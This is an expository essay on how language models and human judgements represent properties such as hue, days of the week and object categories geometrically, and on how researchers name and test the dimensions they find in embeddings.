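Hue is a one-dimensional property whose values trace a curve through the embedding space. If the curve is a perfect circle, the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. A loop that also bends up and down, like the rim of a warped plate, is still a one-dimensional curve, but it needs a subspace of at least three dimensions.

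Principal component analysis can find the flat subspace, since a perfect circle varies in only two directions. But the number of components doesn't distinguish a ring from a filled disc. To find the curve, researchers can link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route between points along the links. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, did this for the years 1900 to 1999, using GPT-2 vectors that a sparse autoencoder had isolated. Ranking the years by their distance from 1900 along the links gave almost exactly the calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Neither method identifies the property the curve represents. Someone has to propose one, such as calendar year, and compare its values with positions along the curve.

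A linear probe can miss a circle if it is fitted to the wrong target. The best linear probe fitted to the four angles in the table predicts 45 degrees for both red and yellow, and 225 degrees for both green and blue. A linear probe fitted to the cosine and sine of each angle makes no errors, and those two numbers determine the angle. A probe for hue may therefore fail because of the chosen target rather than because the vectors lack the information.

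### Why curves arise

Circles can come from simple statistics of text. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, cite an argument that Karkada and others made in 2026, which traces such shapes to a symmetry in how often words occur together. A small example shows the idea. Suppose word2vec's target is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones, so that it depends only on how far apart the seasons are. The table of targets breaks down into one pattern of strength 4, which is the same for every season, and two patterns of strength 2:

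| Pattern | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With these two patterns as coordinates, the seasons lie a quarter-turn apart on a circle, although the program has no information that the year is a cycle.

Real curves often bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. Modell and colleagues suggest that this is useful because later layers use vectors largely through dot products. If the years lay on a straight line, a dot product could only rise or fall steadily from 1900 to 1999, so it couldn't be highest in the middle of the century. But if z runs from −1 for 1900 to 1 for 1999, and the model stores both z and z², the years lie on a parabola and 1 − z² is highest around 1950. With further bends, dot products could compute more functions of the year. This explains why bending could help a model, but it isn't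 evidence that training produced the bends for this reason.

If a curve bends, the straight-line distance between two points no longer matches the distance between the values they stand for. Modell and colleagues showed how to recover it. They assume that for two nearby values, a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is about 1 − a d², where a is some positive constant. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, or about 2a d². A short step of d therefore moves the vector by √(2a) × d, and adding up many short steps gives

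length along the curve = √(2a) × distance between the values

On the hue circle, with distances measured as angles in radians, a is ½ and the two lengths are equal. The distance from red to yellow is 1.57 along the circle and 1.41 in a straight line, but the distance from red to green is 3.14 along the circle and only 2 in a straight line. Cosine similarity therefore identifies neighbouring hues well but is a poor measure of how far apart distant hues are.

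For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the time between the dates. For years in GPT-2, the plain calendar didn't fit because recent years were too far apart. The correlation was 0.99 after Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. They chose this scale after the plain calendar had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For the text embeddings, they kept only the first few principal components and found further structure in the rest.

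### Colour in language models

Colour is a harder test than the calendar, because we can compare a model's arrangement with how people see colour. Modell and colleagues found that English colour names form a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. Distances along the loop matched the hue circle only weakly. The researchers had removed the least saturated and the brightest colours, so the result applies only to hue.

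In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the CIELAB colour space with vectors from BERT and two similar models trained only on text. They used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common. In one test they put each name into 366 simple sentences, averaged its vectors, and checked whether names with similar vectors stood for similar colours. The rank correlation was 0.24 in BERT's best layer, and 0.23 for fastText, which ignores context. These correlations are low, but they disappeared when the colours were shuffled.

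In a second test, they fitted a linear map from the vectors to the three CIELAB numbers. For BERT, the share of variance it explained was 0.76 higher than in a control with shuffled colours. But the samples used for testing had the same 18 names as those used for fitting, so a map could learn the average position of "blue" samples and predict it for every new one. That might work with almost any 18 vectors. Vectors made from simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, which is consistent with this. The first test is therefore the better guide to how closely the two spaces agree, although its result looks much weaker.

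Larger models do well when researchers ask them about colours directly. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, took the 14 lights from Ekman's experiment, converted them to computer colour codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, and asked GPT models to rate how similar each pair was. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Multidimensional scaling of its ratings for a set of 23 colours produced the colour wheel. But a model could compare the numbers in the codes without having learned anything about how colours look, and the training data may have included Ekman's ratings.

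Memorised codes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name new codes. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. They then reassigned the codes so that every name had the wrong code but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%.

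Two papers from 2026 examine the vectors inside open models layer by layer. Singh and Chopra gave models colour codes and made a two-dimensional map from each layer's vectors. The clearest map, from Llama 3 8B, was a circle much like the human one. In most of the models, the match with human judgements was best in an intermediate layer and weakened in later layers.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found a much weaker match using names that people had written for colours. On a scale where 1 means identical geometry, five text-only models peaked at about 0.2 in their first layers and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 by their last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached 0.07 to 0.10. The models' colour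 geometry seems to depend heavily on the most common colour words.

Most of this work measures overall similarity or the order of hues, so it can't show whether a model has separate dimensions for hue, chromaticness and brightness. Abdou and colleagues averaged their results over the three CIELAB numbers, Ekman's lights differ mainly in wavelength, and Singh and Chopra's maps have only two dimensions. Loyola and colleagues came closest to testing this by training separate probes for hue, lightness and chroma, all of which did best in layers 2 to 10. Their highest accuracy, 96.7% in Mistral 7B, was for telling warm colours from cool ones. A single direction would be enough for that task, because it only requires dividing the hue circle in two, and the word "red" in a description would often reveal the answer. The probes show that a model's vectors contain information about each attribute,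 but not that the model has a separate dimension for each.

Models that process images provide better evidence. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which hues formed a closed loop, with the shades people call green bunched together. In *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026), researchers changed the colours in pictures from the image generator FLUX.1 by altering its internal vectors. Compared with naming the colour in the prompt, this cut the error in hue from 0.30 to 0.16 and in lightness from 0.17 to 0.09, but in chroma only from 0.34 to 0.30. However, FLUX.1 learned from pictures, so this result doesn't show what a model can learn about colour from text.

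### Circles for days and months

The best evidence that a language model uses a circle comes from calendar words, such as the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first distinguished two-dimensional patterns that are a single feature from those that are two separate features. They call a pattern reducible if we can rotate it so that its two parts are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible. If the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.8, the second must be 0.6 or −0.6, so the coordinates are dependent and can be active together, and this remains true however we rotate the axes.

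Engels and colleagues searched for such patterns with sparse autoencoders. They grouped the dictionary's directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles in calendar order: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed such circles in Mistral 7B. When 1,000 groups were scored automatically for irreducibility, the three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, which fits fairly well with what the researchers had found by eye. They could interpret few of the other patterns, and it is unclear how common such features are.

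They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10.

For the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a probe that maps the vector for the starting day to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day's position and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt about that day. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the answer depended mostly on the point's angle. This is strong evidence that a plane encodes the starting day, because the intervention removed nearly everything else that distinguished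 one prompt from another.

The circle doesn't prove that the models do the sum by moving round it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition. The circle could represent the starting day while the model calculates the answer in another way.

### Do circles refute linear representation?

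Many researchers had assumed that models represent each concept as a single direction and add the directions together, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that the hypothesis had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that a model combines them by adding their vectors and lengthens a vector when its feature is stronger. A circle contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second, which Olah considers much more important. If the second claim were false, researchers would have to rethink how to interpret a model's weights.

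Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. Their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace, and are called non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Their results also support the second claim. The first principal component of each group tended to track how strongly the feature was present, and the circle widened along that component, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. We would expect this shape if each day had its own direction and a stronger presence meant a longer vector.

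The circles refute the strict version of the hypothesis but not a broader one, which is harder to refute because a large enough subspace can contain any shape. The broader version makes a useful prediction only if the subspaces are small and nearly perpendicular to one another.

We could also keep the strict version by counting every point on a circle as a separate one-dimensional feature. Olah suggested that we could use continuity to choose between the two descriptions. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, one circular feature is more natural than seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

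Gupta and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Clock time moved a day's vector round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock time did. Almost all of the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

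They also changed the vectors and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the direction for clock time, which lies outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its vector mostly stayed in line with one of them but moved closer to the centre, rather than filling the gap between them.

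In another experiment, the researchers moved the vector steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The words for the days explain part of this pattern, and it isn't certain that low sensitivity marks the vectors a model normally produces. But neither problem affects the clock-time experiment, which makes a continuous circle of time unlikely.

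By Olah's test, the days of the week are better described as seven directions arranged in a circle. They still need a plane, because a line cannot put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday and keep the other days in order. Hue is a better candidate for a continuous loop, since there are shades between red and orange, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested it.

### What happens to a circle when we look for single directions

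Principal component analysis finds the plane of an evenly filled circle, but the two axes it returns within that plane are arbitrary. ICA can't determine the axes either, because the circle's points have the same distribution when projected onto any line through its centre.

Seed words such as "red" and "green" define a line from red to green, on which yellow and blue fall at the same point. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* has the same limitation because it represents each feature by the vector of one description. "A very sweet food" describes one end of a scale, but hue has no ends. We would need at least two descriptions, perhaps one for red and one for yellow, and would calculate hue as an angle from both scores.

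A sparse autoencoder instead tends to cut the circle into pieces. Adding a direction for orange between those for red and yellow lowers the penalty, just as a separate direction for French jam did. The same is true all the way round the circle, so a large dictionary will tend to contain many directions spaced along it. With 12 evenly spaced directions, no hue would be more than 15 degrees from the nearest one. Modell and colleagues conjecture that this explains much of the splitting that researchers see in larger dictionaries.

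Each of these directions could have an accurate label, such as "orange" or "Tuesday", but the labels alone would not show that the directions form a circle. Because the circle appears in the angles between the directions, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions before trying to interpret them.

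## Naming a dimension and testing the name

Finding a direction and naming it are separate steps, and either can go wrong without the other. Researchers can give a misleading name to a direction that the model uses, or a sensible name to one that would not reappear after retraining. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat names as hypotheses and complain that researchers have often mistaken them for conclusions.

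Researchers usually choose a name in one of three ways. They can read the items with the highest scores and say what they have in common. They can have a language model do this, which makes it practical to name many thousands of directions. Or they can compare the scores with existing ratings, such as how concrete people find each word, and use the name of the rating that fits best. This last method can only return a name already on the list, and it returns one even when no rating fits well.

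### Why the highest-scoring items mislead

Suppose a sentence's score on some direction is how much it is about food plus how much it is about sport. The top ten sentences will all be about food in a collection of restaurant reviews, and all about sport in a collection of match reports. Two people who each read one list would confidently choose different names for the direction, and each name would cover only half of what the direction measures.

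Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a single neuron in BERT seemed to stand for different concepts depending on which collection of sentences they searched. They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common text collections covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

The same illusion appeared for directions that combine several neurons. Sharkey and colleagues add that top examples often suggest a plausible theme even for an arbitrary direction. As with the word intrusion test, finding a theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special.

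The top items are also a tiny part of the scale, so some experiments show people more of it. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, people saw ten objects from each end of a dimension and suggested up to five labels for the difference. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, people saw up to 21 videos spread over seven levels, from very typical to not typical at all. Seeing more of the scale makes it harder to settle on a name that fits only the extremes, but the name may still not fit items from outside the collection.

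### Choosing the odd one out

Some of the most carefully studied names belong to dimensions that researchers fitted to people's choices. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, used pictures of 1,854 objects, showing people three at a time and asking them to click on the odd one out. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the researchers told participants to focus on the objects but did not say what should make one odd. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so even the 4.7 million choices in the later, larger dataset cover less than 0.5% of them.

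Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, describe how to turn the choices into an embedding. Each object i gets a vector xᵢ, and the probability that people will pair i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

e^(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ · xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ · xₖ) + e^(xⱼ · xₖ))

Suppose the first coordinate measures how man-made something is and the second measures how animal-like it is. A suit is at (1, 0), a car at (1.5, 0) and a flamingo at (0, 2). The suit and the car have a dot product of 1.5, and the other two pairs have 0. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0 is 1, the probability that someone picks the flamingo as the odd one out is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1 + 1), or 69%.

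As in word2vec, the formula uses only dot products, so rotating the space would not change any prediction. Two further requirements rule out most rotations. The first is that no coordinate may be negative. Rotating the example 45 degrees counterclockwise would move the flamingo to (−1.41, 1.41), and rotating it clockwise would give the suit and the car negative coordinates.

If no object lies on an axis, the objects can still turn somewhat without making a coordinate negative. For example, two objects at (2, 1) and (1, 2) can turn by up to 27 degrees either way. To meet the second requirement, sparsity, the original version of the method adds a training penalty proportional to the sum of all the coordinates. A full turn in either direction lowers that sum from 6 to 5.37, so the penalty pushes one of the two objects onto an axis but does not determine which one. The two requirements therefore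 fix the axes well only if the data include enough objects that lack each property altogether.

They also affect which dimensions the method can find. Every dimension runs from none of a property to a lot of it, and most objects should have almost none. Like ICA, the method is therefore better suited to a property such as "made of metal" than to size.

The resulting model predicts choices well. The version by Muttenthaler and colleagues got 63.8% of new choices right, where guessing would get 33.3%. People disagree, so even a perfect model could reach only about 67.3%.

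### What people called the dimensions

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that people could coherently label the 49 dimensions of the embedding by Hebart and colleagues. The labels included categories (food), functions (tool), materials (metal or wood) and appearance (coarse pattern).

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) extended the work to VGG-16, an image classifier. They used the network to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices. For each set of three images, they found the pair whose network vectors had the largest dot product and took the remaining image as the odd one out. The embedding they fitted to these choices had 70 dimensions, and the one they fitted to the 4.7 million human choices had 68.

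To name the network's dimensions, 12 people looked at a grid of images for each one, and each person could suggest up to five labels. The top row held the highest-scoring images, and the lower rows went down to the 32nd percentile. Each human dimension took the name of the dimension from Hebart and colleagues that it correlated with most.

Two members of the laboratory, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, then sorted them all into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear. They agreed 82% of the time on these categories and 90% of the time on whether a dimension reflected one concept, several or none that they could interpret. These are good figures, but they measure agreement about the kind of dimension rather than its name. Two raters could both call a dimension semantic while one thought it meant "tool" and the other "weapon".

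### Do models have the same dimensions?

Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. Object similarities in the two embeddings correlated at 0.55. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually for the rest.

Before comparing the dimensions directly, Mahner and colleagues tested the names of the network's dimensions in several ways. They used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, and the pictures seemed to fit its name. They also edited photographs, for example turning a white toilet black, and the scores mostly changed as expected. Many of the names looked right by these tests.

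The direct comparison exposed errors that the other tests had missed. One of the network's dimensions closely matched a human dimension for animals, and animals were among its highest-scoring images. But some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. "Animal" is therefore a poor description of the dimension as a whole, even though it is a fair description of the highest-scoring images. Similarly, a dimension for stringy things included objects that weren't stringy.

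Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, started with dimensions that people had already named. They asked models that process both images and text to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated the map to match the human dimensions as closely as possible. The table gives the correlations for four of the dimensions.

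| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Having more dimensions to fit with can't alone explain the rise, because ten columns of random numbers fitted to the hues of 360 rocks would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.17. The ratings evidently contained the information about hue, but eight dimensions were too few to represent it.

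These correlations are higher than those for VGG-16, but they come from an easier test. Rotating the map onto the human axes shows that some direction in it tracks lightness, but not that the model has an axis there, because scaling doesn't fix the map's orientation. Mahner and colleagues fitted the network's axes without reference to the human ones, so a match between the two was stronger evidence that the network had that axis.

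### Testing a name

The weakest test is whether people agree on a name. If several people independently suggest "animal", the theme is not one person's invention. But they have all seen the same images, so a misleading selection will mislead them all in the same way.

A name should also predict the scores of items that weren't used to choose it. In a detection test, a judge (a person or a language model) sees only the name and some new items and picks the ones likely to score highly. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the scores themselves, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. The invented scores below are for a dimension like the network's animal dimension.

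| New image | Real score | Score predicted from "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1.8 | 2 |
| frog | 0.3 | 2 |
| birdcage | 1.5 | 0 |
| teapot | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 |

If a detection test used only the tiger, the teapot and the spoon, the name "animal" would classify every item correctly. With the frog and the birdcage included, it gets two out of five wrong, and the correlation between predicted and real scores is only 0.35. The result depends heavily on which low-scoring items the test includes, and random ones are usually too easy, as in Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons. Even a name that passes with difficult items may describe something that often occurs with the property the dimension tracks, such as "animal" for a dimension that tracks fur.

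Repeating both tests on random directions shows whether the chosen dimension is easier to describe than most, though not whether its name is correct.

Retraining tests whether a dimension reappears, not whether its name is right. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted their embedding of objects 20 times from different random starting values and looked for each dimension in the other runs. On average, 87% of the dimensions had matches that correlated above 0.8, compared with 81% for the original version of the method. Word2vec's coordinates match much less well across runs.

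But a dimension can be stable because of the method's assumptions. On choices among 36 foods, the newer method found 5 dimensions and the original found 16, but they predicted new choices about equally well (69.3% and 69.8%). The two methods favor sparse solutions in different ways, and the data weren't enough to choose between their results. Retraining on the same choices also can't reveal what is peculiar to the people who made them. All the participants in the study of objects were online workers in the United States, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a chef might sort foods differently.

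The strongest test is intervention, in which researchers change the dimension's value inside the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the name predicts. Editing a photograph is a weaker version because it tests what affects the dimension, but not how the dimension affects the model's behaviour. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time and measured the effect on the predicted choices, but they did this in the fitted embedding, not in the network. A more demanding version of intervention is to build a replacement from the description. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Cammarata and others replaced parts of an image classifier's curve detector with simple handmade ones.

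Even an intervention with the expected effect can mislead. Suppose a small animal is at (0, 0) and a large one at (2, 0), and the model's output is the second coordinate. The output is 0 for both animals, so the model ignores size. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), however, the large animal is 1.41 further on than the small one. Moving the small animal that far along this direction puts it at (1, 1) and raises the output to 1. We could wrongly conclude that the model uses size, when the output rose only because the intervention changed the second coordinate, which is 0 for both real animals. Checking that the altered vectors resemble ones the model normally produces would help to catch this mistake.

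### Axes from brain recordings

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used magnetic recordings of brain activity, rather than text, to look for names for dimensions. The recordings came from 12 people listening to 60 stories. Andric derived a pattern of brain activity for each word, used ICA to find 20 axes in these patterns, and compared the axes with ratings of the words. Andric then used a separate linear map to connect the axes to the vectors of TinyLlama, a small language model.

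One axis correlated with concreteness at −0.128. Another correlated with pleasantness at 0.114 and emotional intensity at 0.084. Each correlation had a p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce one this strong about once in a thousand tries.

A p-value depends on the number of words as well as the strength of the relationship. With 3,000 words, any correlation stronger than about 0.04 in either direction is significant by the usual standard. The first axis has a correlation of −0.128 with the concreteness ratings, so the two share only 1.6% of their variance. If both followed a bell curve, the axis would put two random words in the right order of concreteness 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship is probably real, but "concreteness" would be a very poor name for the axis.

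The name "animacy" is better supported for the same axis. After Andric controlled for word frequency, length and predictability, words for living and non-living things differed on it by about half a standard deviation. But with a difference that size, a random word for a living thing would fall on the expected side of a random word for a non-living thing only about 65% of the time.

The axis that correlated with pleasantness correlated much more strongly, at 0.51, with how common a word is. But Andric had built frequency into the data by predicting each word's pattern from a few of the word's properties, including its frequency, its part of speech and a measure taken from a language model, rather than using a direct recording. When Andric rebuilt the patterns without frequency, the matching axis correlated with the original one at only 0.19. The paper therefore describes the axis as supervised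 and treats its links with pleasantness and emotional intensity as secondary.

This axis nevertheless passed an intervention test. Adding its direction to TinyLlama's vectors changed the frequency of the words in the model's output by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had almost no effect (−0.02). A direction built directly from common and rare words had a larger effect (1.67). The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01, so an intervention can confirm a direction's name even when another direction fits that name too. In GPT-2, the brain-derived axis for frequency had no clear effect.

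The controls Andric reports make the results much easier to interpret. The best-supported name describes a property that was already in the input. The correlations near 0.1 are still evidence that the axes contain a little information about meaning, but far less than a name suggests.

### When one name covers several dimensions

A name can also be accurate but too broad. In *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with 17,940 Chinese words, each rated from 1 to 7 by thirty people on six dimensions: vision, action, social life, emotion, time and space. They trained a rotation of language models' word vectors that gathered the information about each dimension into its own group of coordinates, then ran principal component analysis within each group.

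This divided the six dimensions into 20 finer ones. Vision split into static things, such as glasses and umbrellas, and dynamic ones, such as leaping and drilling. Emotion split into overall emotional load, negative feeling and positive feeling. The original rating had asked only how much a word involved emotion, so "love" and "grief" could score equally high. "Emotion" was a correct name for that scale, but it didn't distinguish positive feelings from negative ones.

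The new names need testing too. Zhang and colleagues gave the top-ranked words to several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined their suggestions. The same method went wrong with BERT, and some of the names look doubtful. Under time, one component is named "dynastic eras" and another "historical change", but the top words for both are mostly Chinese dynasties, and the second list also includes "Friday". Zhang and colleagues also kept every component whose correlation with its rating was at least 0.1, which excluded only 3 of the 23.

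The split between positive and negative feeling is more convincing, because it agrees with earlier research on emotion. Zhang and colleagues also found that the finer dimensions helped predict brain activity in people listening to stories, but they tested each group of components together, so this doesn't confirm the individual names. All the words were Chinese and the vectors came from news text, which may be why dynasties are so prominent in the time dimension. Repeating the analysis on another language or another kind of writing would show which of the 20 names still fit.

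## Whether geometry alone can settle what a dimension means

Testing a name always requires something besides the embedding itself, such as photographs, ratings or a reader who knows the words. Could someone who had only the points, with no words attached, work out what a dimension is about? A sceptic can argue that nobody could:

1. An embedding learned from text records only relations among words, such as how often they occur together.
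2. We can relabel the points in any way that preserves those relations, and the geometry will stay the same.
3. What a dimension is about can change under such a relabelling.
4. The geometry therefore doesn't determine what a dimension is about, and its name must come from outside.

Four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 could stand for "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". Reversing these labels, or replacing them with "tiny", "small", "large" and "huge", leaves every distance between the points unchanged. Unlike rotating an embedding, which keeps each word attached to its point, these changes assign different words to the same points.

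### Swapping yellow and blue

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke suggested that two people could see colours differently without anything they say revealing it. Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, treats this as a question about symmetry. A swap of colours can stay hidden only if it preserves every relation between colours that people can report.

A hue circle can place red, yellow, green and blue a quarter-turn apart, in that order. Reflecting it across the line from red to green swaps yellow and blue but keeps all the distances between hues the same. Someone who saw colours this way would still say that orange is more like red than like green.

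Similarity judgements would also fail to reveal a complete reversal of the rainbow, but Palmer points out that reports of which shades look pure would reveal it. People with normal colour vision see certain shades of red, yellow, green and blue as pure, whereas orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. A person with a reversed rainbow would instead see as pure the shades that the rest of us call orange, purple, blue-green and yellow-green. These reports would not reveal a swap of yellow and blue, because it exchanges one pure hue for another.

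The swap fails once we add lightness, because the strongest yellows are lighter than the strongest blues, which makes the colour solid asymmetric. The table uses simplified coordinates for red–green, yellow–blue and lightness, with white at (0, 0, 1) and black at (0, 0, 0).

| Colour | Position | Distance from white | Distance from black |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | (0, 1, 0.8) | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| blue | (0, −1, 0.2) | 1.28 | 1.02 |

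Someone who saw blue and yellow swapped would say that blue is lighter than yellow. The swap could stay hidden only if black and white were also swapped, which would make the distances between colors agree again.

Palmer counts three changes that roughly preserve the whole colour solid. We could exchange red with green, exchange both yellow with blue and black with white, or make all of these exchanges at once. The red–green exchange is the most plausible, because people might inherit it. One form of colour blindness puts the medium-wavelength pigment in the eye's long-wavelength cones, and another does the opposite. Anyone who inherited both would have the two pigments exchanged, and might see red and green reversed. Nobody has found such a person, so Palmer concludes that if they exist, the reversal must be very hard to detect. But we would also find no reversal if exchanging the pigments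 didn't exchange the experiences.

Even this symmetry is imperfect once we include words. English has the basic words "orange", "purple" and "pink" for mixtures of red with yellow, blue and white, but no equally basic words for mixtures of green with the same three colours. Colours are also related to things outside the colour space, and *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, maintains that the nature of colour experience depends on these relations as well as those inside the space. Similarly, exchanging "red" and "green" in a text embedding would put "red" near "grass" and "green" near "blood", so we would have to exchange those words too, and then everything related to them.

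Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, rejects the idea of a hidden swap, arguing that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with all the same relations. Even if this is right about experiences, it doesn't answer the sceptic about small embeddings, because four temperatures and four sizes can have exactly the same relations, and we had no trouble specifying both.

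### A corpus of invented words

Suppose we replace every word in a large English corpus with an invented one, so that "dog" always becomes "blick" and "Tuesday" always becomes "frimp". Word2vec treats words as arbitrary symbols, so with the same starting values and noise words it would learn the same vectors as before. Any direction for size would still be there, but we wouldn't recognise the words at either end.

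A patient reader could still work out a good deal from the geometry alone, because each correct guess would make the next one easier. The most frequent words would mostly be grammatical ones such as "the" and "of". A ring of seven words might be the days of the week, and a ring of twelve might be the months. The seven notes of a musical scale could also form a ring, but the days should lie closer to the ring of twelve than the notes do.

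These guesses rely on knowledge that isn't in the vectors, such as the fact that humans wrote the corpus and measured time in weeks and months. A reader who didn't know about weeks could find the same ring of seven points without learning that it had anything to do with time.

### Matching colours without labels

The sceptic's argument is weaker for irregular spaces. If four points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, reversing their labels preserves the distances between them, but if we move the last point to 7, it doesn't. A vocabulary of many thousands of words, each with its own pattern of neighbours, is far more irregular. It probably has no symmetries, so "hot" and "cold" couldn't change places without changing some of the distances. If so, a program should be able to match two spaces of the same irregular shape without any labels.

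Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried this with 93 colours. They collected similarity judgements from 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. They built a space from the judgements of each group of 128 people, then had a program match the colours of two groups by making this total as small as possible:

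sum over all i, j, k and l of (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in the first space, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the second, and Γ_ik is how strongly the program matches i with k. For example, matching red with purple and green with blue adds to the total unless red and green are as far apart in the first space as purple and blue are in the second. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours one to one, so the program ran 200 searches and kept the best result. The researchers used the colours' identities only to score the matches. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

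| Groups | Right colour is the best match | Right colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| normal vision with normal vision | 51% | 94% |
| colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| normal vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Matching the colour spaces of people with normal vision to those of colour-blind people nearly failed. In one such pair of groups, the spaces did not match even though the distances between colours had a correlation of 0.66, probably because reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind space. The results apply to groups rather than individuals, because each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs of colours.

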